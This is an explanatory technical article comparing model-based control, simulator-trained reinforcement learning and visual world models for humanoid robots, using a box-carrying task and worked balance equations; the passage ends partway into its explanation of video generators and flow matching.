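# Model-based control and visual world models for humanoid robots: building, testing and trusting each

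## Two ways to make a humanoid robot act on its own

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, usually with a torso, two arms and two legs. Its makers want that shape because stairs, shelves, door handles and workbenches already suit it. But a body like this has a few dozen joints and falls over unless something keeps adjusting it. A person can make the adjustments through a headset or a joystick, which is called teleoperation. The robot acts on its own when a computer works them out from the robot's own sensors, and engineers have two broad ways to program that computer.

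Model-based control chooses motor commands by computing with explicit equations for the robot's body and its contacts with the world. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, survey thirty years of humanoid research and find that it rested mainly on these methods. The newer way relies on a visual world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next, or a compressed version of it. The robot then acts on the prediction. (A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune until its outputs fit a large set of examples.)

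A simple job is enough to compare the two. A robot standing in front of a shelf has to take a cardboard box off it, turn, walk three steps and set the box down on a table.

### Why a humanoid is hard to control

Suppose a factory arm with six hinges, each driven by its own motor, did the lifting. It would have a motor for every degree of freedom, or independent way of moving. The arm's state is the list of all its positions and velocities. Given the state, the outside forces and the torques (the turning forces the motors apply at the joints), one can compute how the arm will move next. Tedrake (2024), in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, calls such a machine fully actuated, meaning that for any desired acceleration, some set of torques will produce it. If the equations of motion are known, the controller can cancel the effects of gravity and the arm's own swing and make the arm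 follow a chosen motion. Tedrake remarks that the derivation would be no harder for a robot with a hundred joints.

That method requires the robot to be bolted to the floor. A humanoid with N motorised joints has N + 6 degrees of freedom, according to the handbook chapter *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, so a robot with 30 motors has 36. The extra six are the body's position in the room (three numbers) and its orientation (three more). No motor acts on these six directly, which makes the robot underactuated, and it can change them only by pushing against something outside itself.

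The robot has little to push against except the ground, and the ground limits the forces it can use. Tedrake compares a walking robot to a spacecraft with two movable thrusters that fire only in certain places, only in certain directions, and never while being repositioned. Feet can push on the ground but not pull, so no motor, however strong, can bring the robot's centre of mass down faster than gravity does. Feet also slip if the sideways force exceeds the downward force times the coefficient of friction.

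On flat ground a tighter limit usually comes from the size of the feet. The centre of pressure is the average position of all the contact points, weighted by how hard each one presses, and it has to lie inside the outline drawn around those points. If the robot keeps its centre of mass at a constant height and does not start to rotate, Tedrake's equations reduce to

horizontal acceleration = g × d / h

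where g is the acceleration of gravity, h is the height of the centre of mass above the ground, and d is how far the centre of mass lies ahead of the centre of pressure. Take a robot whose centre of mass is one metre up and whose toes reach 10 centimetres in front of it. The hardest it can brake without moving its feet is about 1 metre per second squared. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 would allow nearly six times that. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, braking at that rate would take half a metre, by which point the robot's weight is far beyond its toes. So it has to take another step.

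The box makes balancing even harder. When a 90-kilogram robot holds a 10-kilogram box half a metre in front of itself, the combined centre of mass shifts forward by 5 centimetres, which uses up half the margin at the toes before the robot starts walking.

Contact is another difficulty. A contact is a place where two bodies touch and can pass force to each other, and the force is zero until they touch. The box job involves at least six possible contacts: each foot with the floor, each hand with the box, the box with the shelf, and the box with the table. Each of these six is on or off, which gives 64 combinations at any moment, and the robot has to move through a workable sequence of them. Tedrake notes that engineers can write smoothed equations in which contact forces rise gradually, but that a person or an algorithm still has to decide whether to touch. Methods that improve a motion by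 small adjustments are poorly suited to such all-or-nothing decisions.

Engineers can still try to control a humanoid like a factory arm. Honda's ASIMO, which Tedrake says many considered the state of the art for nearly twenty years, used large joint torques to cancel its natural dynamics and follow a fixed trajectory. It walked smoothly but used roughly 20 times as much energy as a person, scaled for size, and its balance control worked only while the supporting foot was flat on the ground.

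Finally, a humanoid cannot be stopped safely in the usual way. Industrial robots typically protect people by braking their joints to a sudden halt. A humanoid stopped like this becomes a standing pendulum and topples without control, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a humanoid safety project at the German university RPTU. A draft ISO safety standard for industrial mobile robots uses the term "actively controlled stability" for machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

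### Loops, policies and predictions

Every approach to the box job runs as a feedback loop in which the robot measures, chooses a command, carries it out, and measures again. These measurements capture only part of the state. The robot has cameras and proprioception, the sensing of its own joint positions, speeds, forces and orientation. Neither measures the box's weight or the floor's grip, at least until the robot is holding the box and standing on the floor.

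A policy is the rule that maps these observations to actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the term broadly, so that a policy can be a chain of separate modules or one trained network. In robot learning, the word nearly always means a network. One common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction such as "put the box on the table" and outputs actions. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes most VLAs as reactive, meaning that they choose the next few actions from the present view and a little history, without working out how a different action would have changed what follows. That may be fine for grasping a box in plain sight. It is more worrying when a grasp that looks good at the shelf leaves the hands in the wrong place for setting the box down.

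Model-based control and visual world models both involve predicting what will happen next. Model predictive control (MPC), the standard model-based method, computes a short stretch of future motion, executes the first part, then solves the problem again from new measurements. At the shelf, it might compute that drawing the box towards the chest over the next half second keeps the centre of pressure inside the feet, while swinging it sideways does not. A policy built on a visual world model starts from the camera picture and the instruction. It predicts images, or features of images, in which the hands close on the box and the box comes away from the shelf. It must also find the actions that would make this happen, and in some designs one network produces the images and actions together.

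Zhang and colleagues define a world model as anything that predicts how observations or states evolve under candidate actions, which covers both physics equations and video generators. They add that a world model is not a controller by itself, since something must still use the predictions to choose what to do. This seems right. Both camps agree that a robot should predict the effects of its actions, but they differ over what should make the predictions and what form the predictions should take.

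Model-based control uses the equations of mechanics to predict motion in physical units such as positions, velocities and forces. The equations come from Newton, and engineers supply the measured lengths and masses of the robot's parts. This works very well for the robot's own body, but the objects it handles are harder to model. Gu and colleagues explain that a planner can treat a carried object as a fixed external force, which is crude, or include its full dynamics, which requires accurate knowledge of the object's state. Soft objects are harder still, and the methods for them tend to be simplifications made for one task. A half-empty cardboard box with something sliding around inside is also hard to describe with equations.

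A visual world model learns from recordings, often including large amounts of video in which no robot appears. If the footage shows enough sagging cardboard, nobody has to write down how cardboard sags. But images can also leave out physical properties such as weight. A 2-kilogram box and a 12-kilogram box can look identical, though the robot needs very different forces to lift them. Lu and colleagues point out more generally that a future can look plausible even if the robot can't bring it about. A generated clip of a box rising smoothly into a robot's arms is therefore weak evidence that the robot will keep its footing.

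The two also differ in what an engineer can check. In a model-based system, an engineer can read off the estimated mass of the box, the planned force under each foot and the assumed friction, and compare each with a measurement. Lu and colleagues count this among the main strengths of modular systems, but note that errors also spread from one module to the next and that hand-designed descriptions of the world fail when conditions change. With a visual world model, an engineer can watch the predicted video and see whether the hands miss the box, but not how hard they would squeeze it. Because producing full frames is slow, many designs skip the finished video and use features from inside the video network, which Zhang and colleagues regard as harder to interpret and inspect.

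### The policy trained in a simulator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a third approach that fits neither description. It trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, a number that rises as the behaviour gets closer to what the designer wants. A real humanoid would break long before it had practised enough, so training takes place almost entirely in a physics simulator. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes thousands of simulated robots walking in parallel, each with slightly different physical parameters, while a single network learns to operate them all. The company collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours. The RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reports about 150 million simulator runs for each athletic manoeuvre on the humanoid Atlas.

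*Training a humanoid robot for hard work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, explains how their team at Boston Dynamics, the company that builds Atlas, taught the robot to carry a mini-fridge, a more awkward load than the box. They began with a simple animation of the movement. In simulation, they rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge steady in the grippers, while the simulator pushed and pulled on both robot and fridge. After millions of simulated hours, the policy could adapt to fridges of different mass, in different positions, on floors with different grip. It does this largely by proprioception, responding to how the load is behaving as measured at the robot's joints.

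When such a policy runs on the robot, the network takes in sensor readings, does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and outputs motor targets. It doesn't solve equations of motion or compare possible futures. But everything it learned about balance came from a simulator, which uses the same mechanics as a model-based controller. For this reason, Gu and colleagues argue that RL of this kind "can also be viewed as" model-based.

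Whether one accepts the label probably matters less than when the physics is used. If the floor is more slippery than assumed, an engineer can lower the friction value in an MPC system, and the next plan will use it. An RL policy has no separate friction value to change because the assumption is spread through the network's weights, so if training did not cover floors that slippery, the policy must be retrained. The policy also produces no planned force or predicted picture to examine. It shares the physics of the first approach but offers even less to inspect than the second, so it does not fully belong to either.

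Atlas has moved between these approaches. In 2025 Boston Dynamics was using an MPC to carry out the movements of human teleoperators, and the 2026 fridge lift used an RL policy. But an experimental version on wheels combined classical model-based motor control with whole-body RL, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

| Approach | Input | Output | Source of knowledge | Typical update rate |
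|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based control | Estimated state of the robot, its contacts and its load; a goal | Planned motion and contact forces, then joint torques | Equations of mechanics; measured masses and lengths | 5 to 300 times a second for published MPCs, with a faster layer below |
| Visual world model | Camera images and an instruction, often with proprioception | Predicted images or features, and a short run of actions | Video and robot recordings | Usually the slowest; depends on how much video the network generates |
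| RL policy trained in a simulator | Proprioception and a command or reference motion | Targets or torques for the joints | Trial and error in simulated physics | Tens to hundreds of times a second; small networks can go faster |

These rates are approximate. The MPC range comes from the systems that Gu and colleagues tabulate, and much of the spread comes from how detailed each system's model of the body is. The faster layer is a whole-body controller, which computes a command for every joint based only on the present instant. Network rates vary at least as much. Boston Dynamics reports 30 updates a second for an Atlas policy that takes in images, proprioception and language, whereas the newsletter *The Inner Loop, Solve or Predict* (atomsfrontier, 2026) gives 1,000 for the small low-level network in Figure's Helix 02.

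These differences are serious for balance. Suppose the centre of mass of the earlier robot, one metre up, is 1 centimetre ahead of the centre of pressure. By the same equation, if nothing corrects this error, it grows to about 11 centimetres within a second, which is past the toes. A system that needs a second to work out its next move can still choose which box to pick up, but a faster controller has to keep the robot standing in the meantime.

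## How to build a model-based controller

A model-based controller is usually a chain of programs. A state estimator estimates how the body is moving, perception software finds surfaces to step on, and a library supplies motions that engineers prepared in advance. An MPC adapts the chosen motion over the next second or so. A whole-body controller turns the result into torques, and a feedback loop at each joint keeps the motor close to its target.

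Engineers split the job mainly to save computing time. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (Wensing, Posa and colleagues, 2022) sets out a single optimisation problem that would cover most of the chain, and reports that its most general form is still too hard to solve while the robot is moving. The paper describes breaking the problem into pieces as "an art more than a science". Each piece involves a choice, usually between a more accurate answer and a faster one.

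### The equation of motion

Nearly all of these programs depend on one equation, which is Newton's second law written for a body with many joints. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives it in essentially this form:

M(q) v̇ + b(q, v) = Sᵀτ + Σ JᵀF

Here q lists the position and orientation of the robot's trunk, followed by its joint angles. The list v contains the matching velocities, and v̇ the accelerations. For the earlier robot with 30 motors, v has 36 entries.

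The left side of the equation gives the forces and torques that a given motion requires. The mass matrix M(q) determines how much force it takes to accelerate each part of the body, including how moving one part affects the others. It depends on posture, so stretching out an arm changes how the robot responds to the same torque at the hip. The term b(q, v) combines gravity with forces that arise from the robot's current velocity, such as centrifugal force.

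The right side is what the motors and the ground supply. τ lists the 30 motor torques, and Sᵀ puts six zeros above them because no motor acts on the trunk's position or orientation. F is the force at one contact point, and the sum runs over all contact points. The contact Jacobian J is a matrix that converts v into the velocity of that contact point. Its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the contact point into its effect on the trunk and every joint. Lee derives this from the fact that power, which is force times velocity, must be the same at the contact point as when added up over the trunk and joints.

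Because of the six zeros, the top six rows of the equation contain contact forces but no motor torques. Wensing and colleagues explain that these rows are equivalent to two equations for the robot's total momentum:

m r̈ = m g + Σ F

k̇ = Σ (p − r) × F

In these equations, m is the total mass, r the centre of mass, g gravitational acceleration (pointing down), k the angular momentum about the centre of mass, and p the point where each force acts. The first equation means that only gravity and contact forces can accelerate the centre of mass. The second means that a given contact force changes the robot's angular momentum more the farther its line of action passes from the centre of mass. No contact forces act on a robot in mid-air, so its centre of mass follows a fixed arc however it moves its limbs.

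These six rows are where an ambitious motion tends to fail. With strong enough motors, some set of torques will always satisfy the joint rows. The top six need forces that the ground may be unable to provide, because each contact force has to obey

F_n ≥ 0 and |F_t| ≤ μ F_n

where F_n is the part of the force perpendicular to the surface, F_t is the sideways part and μ is the coefficient of friction. Take a 90-kilogram robot holding a 10-kilogram box. While it stands still the floor pushes up with 981 newtons, and if μ is 0.6 the floor can push sideways with at most 589. If the robot drops its hips fast enough to halve the upward force, the sideways limit halves too.

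In three dimensions, the permitted forces form a cone. In *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot*, Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues (2015) used a four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone, because flat-sided shapes are quicker to compute with. The pyramid is safe if the friction value is right, but it excludes about 29% of the available grip in the diagonal directions. They wrote the controller at MIT for an early hydraulic Atlas that weighed 155 kilograms, and it remains one of the most completely documented humanoid controllers.

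### When a push forces a step

On a level floor, with the centre of mass at a constant height h and no rotation, the momentum equations reduce to the earlier formula for braking. The usual name for this model is the linear inverted pendulum. If x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and p is now the centre of pressure,

ẍ = ω² (x − p), with ω = √(g/h)

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the growth rate of a fall, ω, is √(9.81/0.9), or about 3.3 per second. An uncorrected error soon starts doubling about every 0.21 seconds.

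Position and velocity both matter here, and a single number can combine them:

ξ = x + ẋ/ω

Roboticists call ξ the capture point. Differentiating it and substituting the pendulum equation gives ξ̇ = ω (ξ − p), so the capture point moves away from the centre of pressure at a speed proportional to the distance between them. If the robot puts its centre of pressure on the capture point, the capture point stops moving and the centre of mass comes to rest above it.

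Suppose someone bumps into the robot at the shelf. Its centre of mass is directly above its ankles when the push gives it a forward speed of 0.5 metres per second. The capture point moves to 0.5/3.3, or about 0.15 metres ahead of the ankles. If the toes reach only 0.12 metres ahead, the centre of pressure can't get there, so under this model no ankle torque can keep the robot from falling and it has to step. The highest forward speed it could recover from without stepping is 0.12 × 3.3, or about 0.4 metres per second.

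How far the robot must step also depends on where it presses on the ground before the new foot lands. Say the step takes 0.4 seconds. If the robot immediately presses down on its toes, the remaining gap of 3 centimetres grows to about 12, and the new foot must land 24 centimetres ahead. If the pressure stays under the ankles throughout, the foot must lunge 57 centimetres ahead.

A real robot can do slightly better than the pendulum by swinging its arms or bending at the waist, since both change its angular momentum, but the pendulum model still gives a quick estimate of how accurate and fast the rest of the chain has to be.

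### State estimation

The capture point depends on velocity, and the MIT team's Atlas had no sensor that directly measured the velocity of its trunk. Kuindersma and colleagues estimated it by assuming that the standing foot was still, using the joint angles to compute the pelvis's position relative to that foot, and comparing successive positions a few milliseconds apart. While the robot stood motionless, the raw estimate had a standard deviation of 7.6 centimetres per second. Dividing by 3.3 gives an error of 2.3 centimetres in the capture point, nearly as large as the shortfall that forced the step above.

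Filtering each joint's readings reduced the figure to 2.3 centimetres per second. Adding an inertial sensor on the pelvis, which measures rotation and acceleration, reduced it to 1.4, or about 4 millimetres at the capture point. The team combined the sources with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a motion model and corrects the prediction, giving more weight to the less noisy measurements. The filter produced 333 estimates a second.

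Much of the work was correcting for faults specific to one robot. The hydraulic pump shook the inertial sensor at 85 cycles a second, so the team filtered out that frequency. The leg linkages bent under load, so they corrected the measured angles by an amount proportional to the torque. The estimator assumed that the foot stayed still, which was wrong on stairs, where the trailing toe pushes off while it moves. There the controller had to send the estimator a list of the contacts it was using.

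The main choice at this stage is whether to rely only on sensors the robot carries. Leg and inertial sensors work wherever the robot goes, but their estimate of position drifts, and the MIT team needed less than a centimetre of drift per step to cross uneven ground. They corrected the drift by matching laser scans to a map. Motion-capture cameras on the walls avoid drift, but the robot can't leave the room. Smoothing the velocity estimate with a filter delays it. If the delay is 20 milliseconds, a growing error is already about 7% larger by the time the controller responds.

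### Finding surfaces

A robot can walk on a known flat floor without camera input. Anywhere else, the controller's later stages need a set of places where a foot can go, usually a few flat patches extracted from the camera's view.

In 2021 Atlas did this with a depth camera that measured the distance to points around it 15 times a second. Marion (2021), in *How Boston Dynamics makes Atlas run, flip & vault*, explains that the software picked out flat surfaces in each set of points, tracked the rectangular faces of the parkour obstacles over time, and placed footsteps relative to those faces. Engineers also gave the robot a rough map listing the obstacles and the stunt to do at each. If someone moved a box half a metre to one side, Atlas found it and jumped there. If the box was too far from its place on the map, the robot stopped.

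The earlier MIT system needed more help from a human operator. A laser scan marked steep ground as unsafe, the operator clicked on a promising surface, and an algorithm expanded that point into a large obstacle-free region. A planner then assigned each footstep to a region. With 12 steps and 10 regions, there are a trillion possible assignments, even before choosing where in each region the foot should land. Kuindersma and colleagues chose a formulation that let the solver skip nearly all of them, and it typically took 1 to 10 seconds. That is acceptable for a robot that plans before it walks, but far too slow for recovering from a push.

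Flat patches make the geometry manageable, but they omit any unevenness or softness in the surface. A carpet and a concrete floor can give the same patch, although a foot sinks into the carpet. Later stages of the controller have to compensate for what the patches omit.

### A library of motions

Some motions take too long to compute while the robot is moving, so engineers can compute them in advance and store them. They use trajectory optimisation, which searches for an entire motion that obeys the equations and limits. The MIT team's software took between 1 and 10 minutes to find motions such as running and jumping in simulation.

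Each of Atlas's parkour moves in 2021 came from a library of such templates. The robot chose the template that best matched the surfaces it had detected, and the MPC adapted it. Marion gives the example of a template for jumping off a 40-centimetre platform, which also works for a 52-centimetre one. But going straight from a fast forward jog into a backflip would not have worked. Engineers can spend time building a larger library to cover more cases, or keep the library small and build a more capable controller.

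Preparing a template can take a lot of manual work. In *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a dance to the Kuavo 4Pro, a 1.66-metre, 55-kilogram humanoid. They recorded a human dancer with 12 infrared cameras and 53 markers, then scaled the movements to the robot's limbs. The result looked right but broke the laws of motion. In one stride the leg swung at up to 20 radians per second, and the torso tipped over in response. Trajectory optimisation slowed the leg and arms and kept the knee within its torque limit. Processing the dance took about 11 minutes on a workstation, but first someone had to label by hand which feet were on the ground in each of more than ten thousand frames and shorten some strides that were far too long.

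### Model predictive control

The MPC takes the estimated state and the chosen template and solves a problem of this kind:

minimise Φ(x_N) + Σ ℓ(xᵢ, τᵢ, Fᵢ), with i running from 0 to N − 1

subject to:

- x₀ equals the current estimate of the state
- the equation of motion connects each xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁
- contact, friction, joint and torque limits hold at each stage

The state x contains q and v. The horizon is the stretch of future the problem covers, divided into N stages. The solver chooses the states, torques and contact forces at all N stages together, but the robot executes only the first part of the plan before the next solve.

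The cost ℓ is a weighted sum of squared errors, for example in trunk height, walking speed and posture. Φ approximates the cost of whatever happens after the horizon ends. The solver can trade costs against each other, but constraints are supposed to hold regardless. In the dance controller, Zhang, Wu and colleagues put the highest weights on the trunk's position and orientation and low ones on the arms, so that when the robot can't follow the whole dance, it loses accuracy in the arms before it loses balance. They found that the trunk and leg weights needed careful tuning, while the arm weights hardly mattered.

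The solver could decide when each foot and hand touches something, but that brings back the on-or-off choices that smooth optimisation handles badly. Most systems instead use a contact schedule, a fixed timetable of which feet are on the ground at each stage. The solver can still choose where the feet land, but the robot won't grab a railing unless someone has put that contact in the schedule.

Engineers also have to choose the length of the horizon, and the dance project measured its effect. With a 0.6-second horizon, the robot fell. The horizon did not cover a full step, so the MPC could not move the next foothold and used the knee to correct errors, which pushed the knee past its limit. With a 1.2-second horizon, the robot moved its foot and stayed up. But the average solve time rose with the horizon, from 15 milliseconds at 0.8 seconds to 20.6 at 1.2 seconds and 24.3 at 1.4. Running 50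 updates a second leaves 20 milliseconds for each solve, so 1.2 seconds was about the longest horizon the onboard computer could handle.

The right horizon length depends on the task. *CRISP* (2026) describes an MPC for two-armed work on the Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, with a horizon of only 60 milliseconds. Each solve took 8 milliseconds on average and under 14 in 99% of cases. A 60-millisecond horizon could be enough for sharing a slowly moving load between two hands, but judging by the pendulum example, it would be too short for choosing a recovery step, which takes several times as long.

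Finally, the designer has to decide how thoroughly to solve each problem. The dance controller improves its previous answer once and moves on. Lee describes a controller for the MIT Humanoid that does the same, planning over 32 stages and updating about 90 times a second. To save more time, it enforces torque limits only at the first two stages, because later ones will be recomputed before the robot reaches them. This is sensible, but an unfinished answer may violate a constraint, so writing a limit into an MPC does not guarantee that its plan will satisfy it.

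### How much of the body to model

Engineers often replace the full equation of motion, which covers every joint, with a smaller model. Wensing and colleagues classify these models by what each one leaves out.

The linear inverted pendulum is the smallest model. Its equations are linear, so a solver can find the best plan quickly and reliably, but it can't represent a crouch or a swinging arm. A single-rigid-body model treats the robot as one solid block moved by contact forces, which suits robots with light legs. A centroidal model keeps the two momentum equations exactly and usually adds the joint angles, so it accounts for swinging limbs. Every motion the full body can perform is also possible in the centroidal model. But the model leaves out motor torques, so the robot can't carry out some of its plans. A plan may, for example, require more torque than the knee can produce.

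| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | Centre of mass, centre of pressure | Rotation, changes of height, joints | Walking on the MIT team's Atlas (Kuindersma and colleagues) |
| Single rigid body | Position, tilt, separate contact forces | Swinging limbs, joint limits | Simulated G1, 100 updates a second |
| Centroidal | Total momentum, usually joint angles | Motor torques | Kuavo 4Pro, 50 updates a second (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) |
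| Whole body | Every joint and torque | Bending parts, imperfect motors | MIT Humanoid, about 90 updates a second (Lee) |

*Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides the rigid-body example. Its MPC computes footsteps and contact forces together in one problem, which it solves in 8.9 milliseconds on average. In simulation, the G1 recovered from sudden pushes of 245 newtons from behind and 175 newtons from the side.

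The table also shows that a controller with a bigger model can be faster, since the whole-body example updates more often than the centroidal one. Speed also depends on the solver, the shortcuts and the computer, which differ widely between projects. A controller can also combine models. *Right Model, Right Time* (2026) uses a whole-body model for the near future and a simpler one further out, on the theory that detail matters most for the robot's next movements. A two-legged robot walked this way in simulation, but the method has not yet been tested on the real robot.

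Boston Dynamics faced the same choice with Atlas. The 2021 parkour controller modelled the robot by its total centre of mass and inertia, and used these to calculate where to step and how hard to push on the ground. That works when the robot carries nothing. But a heavy load shifts the combined centre of mass towards the toes, as the box did earlier, and a controller without the load in its model would detect the shift only as the robot began to tip.

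By 2023 the model covered the motion of every joint, the momentum of every link and the forces between the robot and whatever it was holding. According to Boston Dynamics, this let Atlas shift its weight backwards before lifting something heavy. Atlas carried a 7.5-kilogram plank while walking and jumping, threw a 7.8-kilogram tool bag up onto a scaffold, and jogged over boxes with a 15.9-kilogram curl bar. In a simulation, a basketball travelling at 20 metres per second struck Atlas while it stood on one foot. It fell unless it was holding a long pole, whose inertia the MPC could use to keep it balanced.

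The larger model also reduced the number of templates needed. For the throw, engineers supplied an ordinary 180-degree jump from the library and a path for the bag, and the MPC combined them into one motion. It could not assign the legs to the jump and the arms to the bag, because the bag's momentum affects the whole robot. These results are persuasive evidence of what the model made possible but weak evidence of reliability, because the company published selected videos and no success rate. Neither controller is still in use.

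### The whole-body controller and the joints

An MPC that updates 50 times a second leaves 20 milliseconds between updates, and if it uses a simplified model, it doesn't produce a torque for every joint. The whole-body controller handles both problems by finding the joint accelerations, torques and contact forces that best match the MPC's plan at the present instant only.

Restricting the problem to one instant makes it much easier. The sensors have already supplied q and v, so M, b and J are known, and the equation of motion is linear in the remaining unknowns. With squared errors as the cost and a pyramid in place of the friction cone, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which solvers can reliably solve for the single best answer. An MPC problem that uses the full equation is not a quadratic program, because M, b and J depend on future postures, which are also unknown.

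For Atlas standing on two feet, the MIT team's optimization problem had 90 unknowns, 30 equations and 112 inequalities. Solving it took about 0.2 milliseconds, because the set of limits the robot has reached rarely changes from one instant to the next, so the solver could start from the previous set. With the rest of its computation included, the controller ran about 800 times a second. The team, Kuindersma and colleagues, also kept a slower, more dependable solver for the rare cases when the fast one found no answer.

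The designer mostly has to set priorities here, because the tasks conflict. The dance controller has six tasks and gives the greatest weight to holding the supporting leg in place, because the other tasks fail if that foot slips. The controller considers only the present, so it can't prepare for what comes next. It will follow a plan into a position it can't recover from, so it depends on the MPC to avoid such plans.

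At the end of the chain, each joint runs a simple rule, often 500 to 1,000 times a second:

τ_command = τ_planned + K_p (q_planned − q) + K_d (q̇_planned − q̇)

The first term is the torque from the layers above. The other two act like a spring and a damper that pull the joint towards its planned angle and speed. If K_p is 200 newton-metres per radian and the knee is 0.05 radians from its planned angle, the spring term adds 10 newton-metres.

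Large gains make the joint accurate and stiff, while small gains let it yield. On Atlas, the MIT team controlled only the torque at the ankles when they couldn't tell the slope of the ground, so that the foot settled onto whatever was under it. For precise positioning, they added velocity feedback and lost some of that compliance.

The assembled chain can work well outside a laboratory. Four Kuavo robots performed the dance for four minutes at the opening of the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, standing 3 metres apart with no safety barriers. The MPC ran at 50 updates a second and the whole-body controller at 500. The robots' feet sank into the venue's soft carpet, and the MPC moved their footsteps to compensate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report no failures, but 16 robot-minutes of one rehearsed routine is too little to reliably estimate how often the robots would fall during a working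 day.

### Whole-body MPC from a standard simulator

Writing all this takes a specialist team, and for years each group built its own robot models and solvers. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler approach. They used MuJoCo, a free physics simulator, as the model inside the MPC and paired it with a standard algorithm, the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR).

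In each cycle, the computer first simulates the previous plan from the latest measured state. At points along the simulated path, it slightly changes each number in the state and each command, then reruns the simulator to see the effect. For a robot with 10 joints, this takes about 42 extra simulation steps per point. The results give a linear approximation of the robot's behaviour near the current plan. The computer also makes a quadratic approximation of the cost, so it can find the best correction exactly by working backwards from the end of the horizon. It does this once per cycle rather than repeating until the plan stops changing. The solution includes new commands and feedback gains, which specify how to alter each command if the robot strays from the plan.

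The controller doesn't need a contact schedule because MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft. A foot can sink a little into the simulated floor, and the force builds up gradually rather than all at once, so small nudges give usable information. With the default settings, the simulated feet slipped, which led to jerky commands. Making them grip better increased the time per cycle on a quadruped from about 10 to 20 milliseconds, which was still fast enough.

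The planner ran about 50 times a second and its feedback gains about 300 times a second, with horizons of 0.35 and 0.5 seconds. It controlled two four-legged Unitree robots, the Go1 and Go2, and made a quadruped walk on its hind legs and the full-sized H1 humanoid walk. When the H1 trotted on the spot for eight seconds, the feedback gains improved tracking by about 30%. Without them, the robot briefly failed and its support frame had to hold it up.

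The main lesson seems to be that whole-body MPC no longer requires custom software. But the controller is still some way from working unaided. It relied on motion-capture cameras, which remove much of the difficulty of state estimation, and it controlled only 10 of the H1's joints. The method is also sensitive to its starting guess and converges poorly over long horizons. Because each simulation step depends on the one before, it gains little from parallel processors.

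### Sampling instead of derivatives

Sampling-based MPC is designed for such processors. Its best-known form, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), makes many copies of the current plan, each with random changes to the commands. It simulates all the copies in parallel and scores each by its total cost S. The new plan is the old one plus an average of the random changes, each weighted in proportion to exp(−S/λ). A smaller λ makes the average favour the best copies more strongly. A copy that costs λ more than the best one gets 37% of the best copy's weight, and one that costs 3λ more gets 5%.

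The method doesn't need derivatives, so sudden contacts are less of a problem. The random changes also sometimes produce a useful contact that nobody planned. In *Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control*, Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the method on a real quadruped, again with MuJoCo as the model. The robot crossed uneven ground, pushed a box to a target and climbed onto a box about as tall as itself.

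Most random changes to a quadruped's walk leave it standing, but on a humanoid most of them cause a fall, and simulating falls wastes computing time. Lee shows that halving the random error takes four times as many samples, so adding samples helps slowly. Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv (2025), in *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral*, reduced the number needed by adapting the spread of the random changes to earlier results, but they too tested a quadruped, and only in simulation.

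*RGB* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the search a better starting point for humanoids by using an RL policy that can already walk. The policy proposes joint positions 50 times a second, and MPPI samples only small variations around them. MPPI also varies the commands at just a few points in time and draws a smooth curve between them, so it has far fewer numbers to search. On a simulated 29-joint G1, the combined controller updated about 280 times a second on average. It corrected the policy's drift when walking straight, and it could follow extra body targets that the policy had never learned, because each target only required another term in the cost function. The controller ran on a desktop processor and has not yet been tested with a real humanoid's sensors and onboard computer.

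## How to build a policy on a visual world model

Every controller in the last section relied on a physical model that engineers wrote. A policy built on a visual world model starts instead from a video generator, a network that turns a picture and a sentence into a short clip. Engineers train the generator further, often on footage of human hands at work and then on recordings from their own robot. They add a way to get actions out of it, then run the policy in a loop that takes in new camera images as the robot moves.

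The main examples in this section are two systems from early 2026. 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) describes 1XWM, which the company built for its home humanoid NEO. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) present NVIDIA's DreamZero, which they tested mainly on the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms. DreamZero is a world-action model (WAM), a policy that learns to predict future video and actions together. Both systems start from a video generator with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

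### How a video generator works

Even a short clip contains millions of numbers, so generators work on a compressed version. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts the frames to a much smaller set of numbers called latents and can turn latents back into frames.

DreamZero and most of the other systems below learn to produce latents by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, the computer mixes a real clip with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads back to the clip:

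x_t = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

loss = average of ‖u(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here x₁ is the real clip in latent form, x₀ is random noise of the same size, and t is a random number between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all clip). The network u receives the mixture, the value of t and the context c, which includes the current camera image and the instruction. Its output should match x₁ − x₀, the straight line from the noise to the clip.

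Suppose one latent number is 0.8 in the real clip and its noise value is −0.4. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct output is 1.2. To generate a new clip, the computer starts from pure noise, computes a direction with the network, takes a small step along it, and repeats. DreamZero's basic version takes 16 such steps.

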